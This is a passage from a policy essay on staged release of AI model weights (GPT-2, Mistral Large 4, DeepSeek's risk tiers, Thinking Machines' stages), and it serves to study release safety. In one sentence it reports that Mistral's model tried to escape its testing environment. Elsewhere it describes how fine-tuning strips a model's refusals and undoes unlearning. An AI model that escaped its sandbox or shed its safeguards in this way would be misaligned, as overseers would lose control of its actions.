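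Evidence from a hosted stage can be useful even if the developer never releases the weights, as with DALL·E 2. Evidence from Stability AI's hosted users would have mattered for the open release only if it had led the company to retrain the model or withhold the weights.

### Mistral Large 4

The closest recent match to a staged release is Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model from the French developer Mistral. *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company opened a preview through its API on 6 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 October. The weights were on Hugging Face by 29 October, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026).

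In the meantime, Mistral offered access through two APIs. It monitored the public one, which automatically blocked malicious requests, especially those related to hacking. The other was private and served cybersecurity companies and state authorities, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. Mistral says they received the same model with lighter moderation and extended cyber capabilities, for red-teaming in real conditions.

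Staging by access can miss what people could do with the weights. The private API reduced this weakness by letting selected testers work with fewer filters, though their tests still did not cover fine-tuning.

Mistral therefore meets the first two conditions. The third is doubtful because Mistral announced a date for the weights on the day the preview opened, before the outside testers had finished. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* (the model's nickname) reports that Mistral would release the weights once security tests were complete. But a model can complete the tests without passing them, and Mistral is not known to have named any result that would have delayed the release.

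One worrying result was already public. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* reports that Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Reuters the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment, but that the company had expected this and prevented it. Mistral did not leave the release date open because of the incident, though it may have had good reasons to consider it harmless.

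During the pause, Mistral also continued training the model for three more weeks, partly in response to users' feedback, and then published the weights of the improved version. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks carried out through typed commands, rose from 28% to 41%. Testers of the early preview had therefore examined a noticeably weaker model than the one Mistral released. Unless Mistral gave them later versions as training went on, it had to judge a stronger model from tests of a weaker one, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

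Mistral reported that the final version refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, compared with 95% for the preview. These averages, taken from the hacking-related prompts in three published test sets, show how the model behaves as Mistral supplies it. They are weak evidence about its behavior after release, because users can remove refusals by fine-tuning, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling. Mistral also featured the cybersecurity companies' results. The consulting firm Booz Allen, for example, praised how well the model detected vulnerabilities in source code, which helps customers defend a network but does not show how much the model would help an attacker.

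Mistral also warned that its API safeguards do not carry over when people run the model themselves, the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). The company was adjusting its safeguards using data from live monitoring, so at least some of what it learned from watching users went into safeguards that people who download the weights do not get.

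The preview had clear commercial uses. Early customers wanted more control over how long the model spent reasoning, and Mistral added two faster modes for them. Mistral also had a product to offer while training continued. The preview may still have had a real safety purpose, and the private API would have been an odd expense without one. But the published record fits a product preview that included security testing at least as well as it fits a release that depended on the tests.

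### What nobody has repeated

The table applies the three conditions to each case. "Not shown" means the developer may have let evidence affect its decision but has published nothing to show it.

| Release | Order of access | Access grew in steps | Pause used to gather evidence | Next step depended on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Smaller weights, then larger | Yes | Yes | Promised, but no finding is known to have changed the plan |
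| CLIP, from 2021 | Several sizes, order not established | Not established | Not established | Not shown |
| OPT, 2022 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not shown |
| Stable Diffusion, 2022 | Hosted, then weights | Yes | Partly, in a beta test | Not shown |
| Llama 2 34B | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not shown |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | Weights after a reported postponement | No | No public stage to observe | No |
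| Inkling, 2026 | Larger weights, then smaller | Yes | Yes, but from tests rather than public use | Not shown |
| Mistral Large 4, 2026 | Hosted, then weights | Yes | Yes | Not shown, and the date was set in advance |

Stability AI and Mistral have both staged releases since GPT-2 by letting the public use a hosted model before publishing its weights. Mistral used the interval for outside testing. But their pauses were much shorter than OpenAI's. Mistral's lasted about three weeks, while OpenAI's shortest was 77 days. By the same formula as before, if misuse starts after a median lag of eight months, about 6% of it would start within three weeks.

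The claim holds up better for staging by size. Except possibly with CLIP and Meta's models, none of these developers released the weights of progressively larger versions and used the months between releases to watch how the public used them and commission research. OpenAI reported what it had learned from both in August 2019, when it could still have withheld the full model. Mistral published its main results together with the weights, too late for outsiders to influence the decision to release them.

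No developer is publicly known to have stopped or postponed a stage of these releases, including GPT-2's, because of what an earlier stage revealed. Some may have done so, since a developer that finds a problem can withhold the weights without telling anyone.

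## Why developers stopped staging releases by model size

In August 2019, before it had published the full GPT-2 model, OpenAI thought that staged release combined with research partnerships was likely to become "a key foundation of responsible publication in AI". Less than ten months later, it launched GPT-3 without publishing any of the weights.

Staging by size ended in two ways, which may have different causes. Some developers, including OpenAI, stopped publishing the weights of their best language models. Others kept publishing weights but did not wait to see how people used a smaller version before releasing a larger one.

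Solaiman surveyed systems from 2018 to 2022 and found that developers restricted access to language models more often after GPT-2. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters were mostly open, while more powerful ones tended to be closed, especially at large companies. The full GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest GPT-3 had 175 billion. The most open systems usually came from smaller organisations founded on openness. Because the companies with the largest models also had the most to sell, the trend alone does not show whether they withheld weights for safety or commercial reasons.

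### GPT-3 and hosted access

OpenAI opened its API on 11 June 2020, about seven months after it published the full GPT-2. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API over publishing the models. Selling access "helps us pay for our ongoing AI research, safety, and policy efforts". Few organisations except larger companies could have afforded to run the models themselves. And OpenAI could respond to misuse, so it felt "inherently safer to release them via an API and broaden access over time".

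Staging by access means letting more people use a model over time. OpenAI began with a private beta of its API and reviewed every application before it could go live, asking how open-ended it was, who would use it and how its makers would deal with misuse. It promised to cut off anyone who used the API for harassment, spam or deception. By March 2022 OpenAI had ended the waiting list, saying it had become more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. It published no figures to support this, but it did justify the wider release with what it had learned from the narrower one.

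Research partnerships moved to the API too. The Middlebury Institute, whose researchers had fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing, was among the first academic users. By September 2020 the academic programme had tens of thousands of applicants and places for very few of them, so limited access still restricted outside research. Customers could fine-tune GPT-3 on their own data through the API, which gave them some of the freedom of having the weights while the altered model stayed on OpenAI's servers.

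OpenAI's later experience supports the argument about misuse. By 2022 it had stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3, and it later worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) pointed out that it could not have disrupted these groups if they had been running the models on their own hardware. The groups may have switched to another model afterwards, so the case shows that OpenAI could control the use of its own models, but not how much harm this prevented.

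The argument about running costs is weaker, because a developer can publish the weights of an expensive model and let other companies run it and sell access to small businesses. When OpenAI recounted its reasons in 2024, it quoted the ones about money and misuse but not the one about running costs.

Staging by size is a way to work up to publishing the largest model. The simplest explanation for why OpenAI also withheld the smaller versions of GPT-3 is that it no longer planned to publish the largest. Running costs and misuse do not explain the decision, because a version about the size of the full GPT-2 would have run on modest hardware and probably added little risk beyond that of models people could already download. OpenAI did not tell API users which sizes they were using. Solaiman notes that outsiders worked them out with testing software from EleutherAI, the volunteer group behind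 GPT-J.

Hosted access also cannot explain every closed model. *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, May 2022) described Google and DeepMind as having released only papers about their largest models. The companies had neither public usage logs nor access fees from those models, so they must have had other reasons to withhold the weights.

Whether staged release declined at all depends partly on what people mean by it. In 2022, Liang and colleagues still described OpenAI as an advocate of staged release, when the public could use its language models only through the API. *Staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the term has become vaguer since GPT-2.

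Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release, wrote on X in 2025 that it had "foreshadowed" iterative deployment, OpenAI's current practice of releasing a system, learning from how people use it and adjusting the safeguards. On this view, each whole model serves as a stage for the next. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time, and he doubted that OpenAI's systems would always be that similar. Staging by size also works less well when successive releases differ more.

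### The commercial value of weights

A developer that publishes its weights lets anyone sell access to the same model without having paid to train it. The more a model costs to train and the more customers would pay for it, the more the developer gives up by publishing.

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, during the staged release of GPT-2. OpenAI wrote at the time that it needed a lot of capital for computing. It said the obvious way to cover the cost was to build a product, but it feared that this would change its focus, so it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" instead. *Why the nonprofit OpenAI made GPT-3 a commercial product* quotes the passage and argues that OpenAI was becoming a product company anyway. OpenAI opened its API less than a year after the investment and licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft in September 2020.

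This is good evidence that OpenAI needed income and expected its models to provide it. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI withheld the weights because they were valuable, since OpenAI never gave that reason. The closest it came was in 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, cited competition and safety as reasons for not disclosing how OpenAI had built GPT-4. He was talking about technical details, but a company that keeps those from its competitors would be very unlikely to give them the finished model.

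In 2020 an API was both safer and more profitable than publishing the weights, so OpenAI's choice of an API doesn't show whether safety or profit mattered more. Its release of weights for CLIP and Whisper, a model that transcribes speech, in the following years doesn't settle the question either, because these models were less suited to producing spam or propaganda than GPT-3, and OpenAI's main products didn't depend on them.

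The clearest sign that commercial considerations mattered is that OpenAI decided to publish weights again when those considerations changed. Willison (2025) quotes Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, announcing an open language model, "our first since GPT-2". Lightcap attributed the decision to demand from start-ups and developers who wanted to fine-tune a model for specialised work, run it on their own premises or keep full control of their data. Publishing weights was as irreversible in 2025 as in 2020, though OpenAI may also have become more confident in its safety tests.

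Companies that publish weights have commercial reasons not to pause between model sizes. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI listed brand, recruitment and attracting outside developers among the reasons companies invest in open releases. A company that publishes its smallest model and then waits three months delays most of those benefits, since the largest model usually gets the most attention.

### Whether the GPT-2 trial put developers off

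Developers might have dropped staged release because they learned too little from OpenAI's 2019 trial. After nine months, OpenAI had one survey that it linked to its decision and a null finding that ruled out little. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review during the trial that staging was not particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, though it might set a precedent for later projects.

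OpenAI has never said that it found the trial disappointing. In November 2019 it said the experience had given it "valuable insight" into publication norms. In 2024 it was more positive, saying that when it did not observe significant misuse, "this gave us the confidence" to publish the full model. OpenAI gave the lack of observed misuse less weight in 2019, when it also relied on Cornell's survey and wanted to complete a test case. Given these statements, OpenAI is unlikely to have abandoned the method because it produced too little evidence, whether or not the confidence was justified.

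A more modest version of this explanation has some support. In 2022 OpenAI wrote that it had learned "far more than would have been possible through research alone" about misuse by deploying its models. It was comparing deployment with laboratory research, not with GPT-2's stages. But the API gave OpenAI records of what people asked for, whereas for GPT-2 it had relied mainly on reading forums. OpenAI may have come to prefer the API because it provided better evidence, without ever deciding that the staged release had failed.

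Ridicule is another possible cause. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, recalls that the release was "extremely unpopular". Besides the charges of publicity-seeking and secrecy, he remembers some people seeing it as the work of young people making claims about a world they did not understand. He advises people to expect a reaction if they depart from a norm because of a future they imagine.

Solaiman found that developers became less open after 2019, which suggests that mockery did not deter them from withholding models. OpenAI became more restrictive with GPT-3, and the GROVER team and Hugging Face had adopted approaches similar to GPT-2's within three months of the worst headlines.

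Ridicule could still have changed how developers withheld models. OpenAI had told the public that GPT-2 might be dangerous and that it would decide later whether to publish the model, and this invited people to argue about the decision. A private beta for a commercial product invites less argument because few people expect a company to give its product away. If the API did draw less of this criticism, that would explain why, but neither Clark nor OpenAI gives this as a reason for the change.

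How people remember GPT-2 may matter more for future decisions than the ridicule did at the time. Brundage objected to OpenAI's 2025 account partly because it seemed to set a burden of proof that makes concerns "alarmist" unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. A developer could hardly stage a release under that rule, since it pauses because it does not yet have the evidence.

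Clark has drawn a different lesson and now distrusts policies that depend on one confident forecast of the risks, including some proposals to license AI development or make large open releases harder. He still supports the original GPT-2 announcement's recommendation that governments systematically monitor how AI spreads, how it affects society and how fast its capabilities grow.

### Developers committed to openness

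Some developers never considered staging useful because publishing was the purpose of their work, and a pause would have kept the models from the people they had built them for. EleutherAI released its models, code and training data. BigScience, a research project led by Hugging Face, brought together more than 1,000 researchers to build the language model BLOOM in public.

Leahy's case shows how far opinion could move. In 2019 he cancelled the release of his copy of GPT-2, partly to support OpenAI's example. The following year he helped found EleutherAI. Liang and colleagues cite him for the argument that a sufficiently detailed paper can be as useful to a well-resourced misuser as the model itself. If so, publishing the paper but withholding the weights stops only people with less money, including most academic researchers. Liang and colleagues reply that a paper is rarely enough in practice,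 because reproducing a large model also takes code, data and computing power.

Competition and a commitment to openness are separate explanations for unstaged releases. A group that believes in openness would publish even if it had no rivals. A company that competes with other open developers might prefer to wait but see no benefit in it, because both its customers and people who want to misuse its model can download a similar one.

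GPT-3 had no such competition in 2020. The first downloadable language model of its size was probably Meta's OPT-175B, which appeared about two years later, while a public copy of the full GPT-2 had taken about six months. By the earlier formula for replication lag, withholding GPT-3's weights could have caused a much longer delay than withholding GPT-2's did for people unable to train their own model. Developers therefore stopped staging releases by size at a time when withholding the largest version would have offered the most protection.

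Since 2023, competition has given companies a much stronger reason not to stage releases by size, because open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only a few months. This explanation is an inference from their incentives, and no company is known to have given it.

### The 2022 call for shared norms

Liang and colleagues published their proposal in May 2022, when developers had very different release practices. The researchers thought it was a mistake for each developer to set its own policy, because a single unsafe release could harm everyone, and developers that did not share what they learned would each have to discover the same harms. They also worried that pressure to move quickly would lead companies to spend too little on responsible AI. A developer that pauses bears the burden of the delay itself, while much of the benefit goes to others.

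They wanted developers to release models in stages that each widened either what was shared or who received it, but they did not propose to revive staging by size. A model might go first to trusted colleagues, then to researchers who apply, and finally to the public. Each step would depend on conditions. Before public release, for example, enough time would have to pass for analysis and the model would have to meet a safety standard. OpenAI's 2019 definition had included the time for analysis but no standard to meet.

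A review board would handle the middle step, access for researchers:

1. A developer announces which models are available and what research it considers most important.
2. A researcher submits a short proposal that explains the purpose of the work, the access it requires and how to manage the risks.
3. At least three reviewers assess it, one of them from the developer, and the board recommends whether to approve, reject or defer it.
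4. The developer makes the final decision and, if it approves, provides the access.

The developer could overrule the board, but other people would know. Liang and colleagues hoped that norms would emerge from many such decisions about particular researchers and models. A researcher who already had results from a smaller model could also make a stronger case for access to a larger one. This is a more modest use of a small model than OpenAI's, because it helps show whether a study is worth running on the large model without assuming that the large model will behave the same way.

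The board would have addressed some of the problems with OpenAI's partnerships, since the developer would no longer choose its partners in private. It would not have changed much about misuse. The proposal covered research access but not products or public testing, so the board would have learned little about what ordinary users did. Participation would also have been voluntary, and developers would still have made the final decisions.

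Brundage, Clark and Solaiman all commented on drafts of the proposal, though that doesn't mean they endorsed it. Writing in 2023, Solaiman credited the proposal with making space for discussion but found that the field still had no standards body and no obvious organisation to convene one. She also noted that some researchers continued to recommend staged release. Developers had stopped using it by then, and these researchers had no way to make them adopt it.

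### Testing in place of waiting

A developer can also fine-tune its own model to comply with harmful requests before publishing it, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling. Developers may have come to see this as more informative than waiting for somebody to misuse a smaller version. In a 2024 comment, OpenAI recommended this for open-weight releases, saying that tests should cover the changes a malicious user could feasibly make. OpenAI had already done some testing of this kind when it studied whether GPT-4 could help people create biological threats.

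This cannot explain the decision about GPT-3. In 2020 OpenAI chose an API partly because it found the uses of its models hard to predict, which is a reason to monitor users rather than rely on tests. It still held that view in 2024, when it repeated an earlier statement that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" in the same comment that recommended fine-tuning tests.

The two positions are consistent if they apply to different kinds of release. A developer can correct mistakes in a hosted model after launch, so learning from users makes sense. It has more reason to look for the worst case before release when it publishes the weights, because it cannot correct mistakes in them afterward. Testing before release is therefore a plausible reason why OpenAI did not return to staging by size when it published a language model's weights again in 2025.

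This explanation is harder to apply to smaller developers. OpenAI argued that only the makers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more should be expected to test for catastrophic risks, because such tests could use up much of a cheaper model's budget. A small developer that followed this advice would publish all its models without staging them or testing them for those risks, so testing could not have replaced staging in its case.

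### Which causes came early enough

By June 2020, OpenAI had stopped staging releases by model size, so later events cannot have caused that decision. The table shows when each explanation began to apply and which developers it could account for.

| Explanation | In force by mid-2020? | Developers it could explain | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access gave more control | Yes | Those that sold access and kept the weights | Strong: OpenAI's stated reason and later conduct |
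| Weights were commercially valuable | Yes | Those that kept the weights | Strong for the need for income, indirect for the rest |
| Commitment to openness | Yes, for some groups | EleutherAI, BigScience and similar groups | Good, from their purpose and conduct |
| Competition among open models | Hardly | Companies that publish weights | Conjecture, stronger since 2023 |
| The trial taught too little | Yes | OpenAI and those who watched it | Conjecture, against OpenAI's own account |
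| Ridicule | Yes | OpenAI and those who watched it | Conjecture, since developers became more closed |
| Testing became more informative | No | Large developers that publish weights | Plausible for recent releases |

Control and income are enough to explain OpenAI's change, and OpenAI named both at the time. How much each mattered is unknown. A decision in which the two conflicted would be better evidence, such as OpenAI withholding a model because of the risk when publishing it would have been profitable.

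There is less evidence about companies that publish weights, and their decisions are less likely to have a single cause. Meta could have skipped stages because it wanted outside developers to adopt its models, because rivals were publishing, or because it considered the risks low. These reasons would lead to the same release schedule but different responses if circumstances changed. A company that skips stages because of its rivals might agree to pause if they paused too, while one that sees little risk would first need evidence that its models are dangerous.

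## What developers and researchers now propose

In 2026, two companies that publish model weights set out in writing when they would hold a model back. Thinking Machines described a series of stages in July, shortly after releasing Inkling, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek published release conditions in December. Neither scheme is based on staging by model size. Researchers have also proposed schemes. The companies' and researchers' schemes differ in what they stage, what evidence a model needs to advance, who decides, and what can stop a release.

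### From hosted access to weights

Thinking Machines proposes to widen access to a single model in steps:

1. A limited group uses the model through a hosted service.
2. Anyone can use the hosted service, and the company monitors it.
3. Users fine-tune the model on the company's servers, with their own data and training methods, but cannot download it.
4. The company publishes the weights, if the evidence supports it.

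The last step is optional. A model that the company holds back may also become safe to publish later, once defences have improved.

The first users would include defenders, who could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before the model reached everyone else. Anthropic did something similar in 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave a few trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities. The company would then open the hosted service to the public and learn what kinds of misuse to expect once people can remove its controls. Hosted fine-tuning would let vetted defenders build their own tools, such as filters that block harmful requests.

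Thinking Machines would also let vetted safety researchers study the model's internals. Researchers studying open-weight models have already found that a model's refusals can depend on the first few words of its answer, or on a single pattern in its internal calculations that a user can remove.

Most of this gives defenders time. The company can learn what ordinary users attempt only from the monitored public service, which keeps logs, something OpenAI didn't have for GPT-2. But someone who is planning a serious crime and expects the weights to be released later has a good reason to wait for them, and the misusers in the logs would then mostly be careless or impatient people.

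Tse and colleagues recommend similar options for models of intermediate risk, including downloads for approved users only. Their example is GLM-5.3, a model from Z.AI, which co-wrote their framework. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and opened an API, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations. This account is based on Z.AI's own statement of August 2026 and, as with Mistral Large 4, includes no result that would have stopped the release.

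*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers that depend more on who the user is. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as they apply for medical data from UK Biobank. Others could experiment in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can use the model without obtaining its weights. Access need not widen over time, and Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may never be safe enough to open.

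### DeepSeek's three tiers

In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the company for releasing its V3.2 model without any sign of safety testing. DeepSeek may have run tests and kept the results private, but outsiders had no way to know. 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026.

According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek assesses each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. In each area it compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the most capable models of any kind, and assigns a tier. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) gives the release conditions in more detail.

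| Tier | Ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Passes the applicable safety tests |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards and committee approval |
| L3 | Level with or above the frontier models | Committee approval and a documented safety margin below the red line |

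A red line is the limit DeepSeek sets on acceptable risk. DeepSeek assesses models area by area, so a model that trails its rivals in general rankings can still face strict conditions if it is unusually good at hacking. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, release another version instead or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

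Under these tiers, DeepSeek tests and classifies a finished model, then decides whether to publish the weights. It does not need evidence from an earlier round of public use. An L1 model can go straight to public download, and even at L3 the required evidence is a risk analysis, which DeepSeek could complete before anyone outside the company had used the model.

Two parts of the policy leave room for staging. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* reports that DeepSeek must consider a staged release at L2, though it could decide against one. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that DeepSeek also judges hosted access and weights separately, so approval for one does not carry over to the other. The company could therefore stage a release by access, hosting a model for several months and using the logs when deciding about the weights, but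 judging the two separately does not require this.

Unlike staged observation, a gate tests the actual model rather than a smaller one, and it does not depend on misuse starting and being noticed within a few weeks. However, tests cover only the dangers somebody thought of, while watching users can reveal others, such as the medical spam on GPT-3.

Exame quotes DeepSeek as writing that the question is rarely whether to release a model, and more often through which channel and on what conditions. Tse and colleagues make almost the same point. Concordia AI, which co-wrote their framework, published an assessment of DeepSeek-V4-Pro eight days before the policy came out, and 程 reports that DeepSeek commissioned the assessment. The framework may therefore have influenced the policy.

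### The evidence a model needs

Thinking Machines has acknowledged that, as of July, it had not settled what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, how much uncertainty it would accept, what change in a model's abilities should cause a pause, or how to measure whether defenders were ready. It planned to publish a fuller framework with evaluations, access criteria and stop conditions, which are results named in advance that halt or delay the next stage. Without stop conditions, a company can find reasons to continue whatever it learns. OpenAI's 2019 plan also had this weakness.

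Tse and colleagues want developers to test a model by fine-tuning and otherwise altering it as an attacker would, because ordinary prompts reveal only the minimum that a misuser could get out of it. Developers should then compare the altered model with tools that people can already obtain. They should also repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the model's training, design, available tools or release method. Under that rule, Mistral would have had to retest Large 4 after the three weeks of extra training between its preview and the release of the weights.

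The results help place a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights with ordinary precautions. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage the release, and in the red zone, it should suspend the release until it has evaluated the model again. The developer chooses a zone by weighing the risk of misuse against society's ability to withstand the harm. That risk depends on where people will run the model, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do.

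Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement rather than a separate test for each factor. This lets a developer account for, say, better defences against hacking, but two careful developers could put the same model in different zones. The only firm guidance on where to set the limit is that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one.

DeepSeek tests a model's inclinations as well as its abilities, since a model that can deceive people may have no tendency to do so. That distinction is useful for a hosted service but less reassuring for published weights, because anyone who downloads them can change the model's tendencies through further training, and the ability is already there.

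The policy also relies heavily on judgement for its most important part, the red lines. DeepSeek writes that it based them mainly on expert opinion and an international discussion that is still developing, according to the Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. This may be unavoidable while nobody can measure the risks well, but it makes the size of the required safety margin hard to check.

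### Who decides

DeepSeek has given the decision on releasing L2 and L3 weights to an ethics committee of at least seven people. 刘 reports that the members come from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that they can invite outside experts when necessary. The committee is therefore reviewing its own company's release, and DeepSeek only has to record the L3 safety margin internally. 刘 doubts that AI companies will always keep safety promises they wrote themselves when those promises conflict with their business.

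Liang and colleagues proposed a review board in 2022 that would bring in outside reviewers but leave the final decision to the developer. Özcan and colleagues would give outsiders more influence over the standard by having government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute develop thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. A developer could then present a safety case, which sets out a precise claim about the model's safety, the evidence for it and the argument connecting the two.

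These institutes have different priorities. In 2025 the British one concentrated on the most advanced models, Singapore's seemed more interested in particular applications, and the American one's direction was uncertain. If one institute enforced a threshold at home, the country's citizens could still download weights published abroad, so Özcan and colleagues also want the institutes to agree on common standards.

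| Scheme | What it stages | Evidence for the next step | Who decides | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Access to one model, from hosted use to possible release of weights | Tests, monitored use and the state of defences | The company | Not yet specified in July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Nothing by default, though L2 models may have a staged release | Comparison with other models, and risk analysis | An internal committee at L2 and L3 | Unacceptable risk, or no documented margin at L3 |
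| Tse and colleagues | Access to yellow-zone models | Tests of altered models, compared with existing tools | The developer, with outside audits for the most capable models | Crossing a red line |
| Özcan and colleagues | Access according to risk and the user's credentials | Risk assessment against shared standards | The developer, within standards set by others | Risk too high for any open tier |

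### What people can do only with the weights

When a company offers fine-tuning during a hosted stage, it can watch people train the model for new purposes, so it is less likely to miss abilities that appear only after the model is altered. But the company can also refuse dangerous training data and keep its filters running, so the stage still does not reproduce what a misuser could do privately.

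Developers can partly close the gap by attacking their own model, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling. DeepSeek will test candidates for open release without the safeguards of its hosted service, according to TechNode. This is a milder test than attacking the model if the model keeps the refusals it learned in training. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on only ten unrelated examples defeated an advanced method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. A developer that tests only the unaltered weights could badly underestimate what people will do with them.

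Developers could instead keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Thinking Machines suspects that some abilities in biology depend on particular documents, such as laboratory protocols, which a developer could remove from the training data. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data resist malicious fine-tuning much better than models that developers tried to correct afterwards, and that filtering did not reduce performance on unrelated tasks. But a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt or let the model look it up, and a capable model might deduce some of it.

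If filtering works, monitoring during hosted stages would reveal more, because what users can do with the hosted model would be closer to what they could do after altering the weights.

### How comparison with rivals can raise the risk

A developer that compares its model only with existing ones can keep increasing the risk in small steps. Suppose each release adds 5% to the risk from the models already available, and every developer considers 5% acceptable. After ten releases the risk is 63% higher, although nobody approved an increase of that size. OpenAI's comparisons of each GPT-2 version with the previous one had the same weakness.

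DeepSeek's tiers allow this, but not through L1. An L1 model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model, so releasing it cannot raise the standard of comparison. An L2 release can, because later models that fall just short of it then belong in L1. The same happens when a rival publishes a stronger model. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones, so a model that DeepSeek placed in L3 in December could drop to L1 between the following April and July, even if neither the model nor the harm people could do with it had changed.

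The argument for allowing this is that the model adds little risk once a stronger one is available for download. That is less convincing if the new model is cheaper to run or easier to adapt, which is why Thinking Machines considers a finding of no new dangerous ability "important but not sufficient".

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the total risk their releases have added. DeepSeek could also measure every model against a fixed limit. As 刘 and IT之家 describe the policy, red-line analysis begins at L2, so a model can be exempt just because someone else has published a more capable one.

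### Developers that do not wait

A careful developer that takes months over its stages may lose users to a less careful one. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025. Anthropic had warned that its hosted model Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek published, with few restrictions, the weights of its updated R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The example shows how differently two developers could treat models of similar general ability, though R1 was not necessarily as risky, because those benchmarks did not measure the same danger.

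Few developers publish enough for outsiders to judge how careful they are. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety test results for 3.6% of them, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. Companies may have tested some of the others privately. Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced hacking abilities, so missing test results do not always mean that a company took no precautions.

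Comparing its model with rivals' limits the business DeepSeek could lose by being cautious, because the strictest conditions apply only when its model is ahead of what people can already download. But this gives the least cautious capable developer the most influence. Once that developer publishes a stronger model, everyone else using the same rule can treat theirs as L1. A fixed limit would prevent this, but a company that kept to one could end up withholding a model long after equivalents were public. Inc. Russia points out that customers who need to run a model on their own computers could turn to Alibaba or Moonshot AI.

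Shared standards would reduce this conflict by requiring rivals to wait too. Until then, a developer can at least keep its stages short. Thinking Machines wants stages to move fast enough that what defenders learn is still useful. That pace suits software repairs that take days or weeks, but it is too fast to reveal misuse that takes eight months to appear.

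## How to design stages whose evidence can change the decision

A stage can inform a developer's decision only if at least one possible result would change what the developer does next. The developer can check this before the stage begins by listing the possible results and what it would do after each. If it would publish the weights in every case, or withhold them in every case, the stage cannot inform the decision.

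In decision theory, the value of information is the expected gain from making a choice with a piece of evidence rather than without it. This value is zero when no result would change the choice. The same survey can therefore be valuable to an undecided developer but have no value to one that has already decided.

### Why waiting has value before an irreversible act

Economists worked out how to value delay while studying decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered irreversible development. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. A planner can leave a forest standing this year and still fell it next year, when its worth may be clearer. Comparing only the average benefits and harms overlooks this option because it treats the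 choice as now or never.

Quasi-option value is environmental economists' term for the extra value of keeping that choice open. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying a decision, when the outcome is uncertain and the delay allows people to learn. The concept applies to model weights because a developer that withholds them can still publish later, but can't take them back after publishing.

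*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) gives the corrected rule for choosing between acting now and acting later. Acting now is right only if its expected net benefit exceeds the value of still being able to act later, even if nothing new is learned, plus the quasi-option value, which is the value that learning adds.

Waiting is not always the best choice. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's warning that an irreversible act can still be worth doing. Evidence also has to be worth the resources needed to collect it.

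Fisher and Hanemann distinguish learning that requires acting first from learning that doesn't, and the difference matters for staged release. Biologists can find out whether the plants in a forest have medicinal uses without felling any trees, and this kind of learning strengthens the case for waiting. An oil company has to drill some exploratory wells to find out whether an offshore field is worth exploiting. Learning of that kind strengthens the case for a small first step, and how small depends on how much the step reveals.

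A partner commissioned to study a model can measure how well it writes phishing messages before anyone else has it, but finding out what the public will do with the weights generally requires releasing them. A developer should therefore answer as many questions as it can in private and design its public stages around those that remain.

### A rule for when a pause pays

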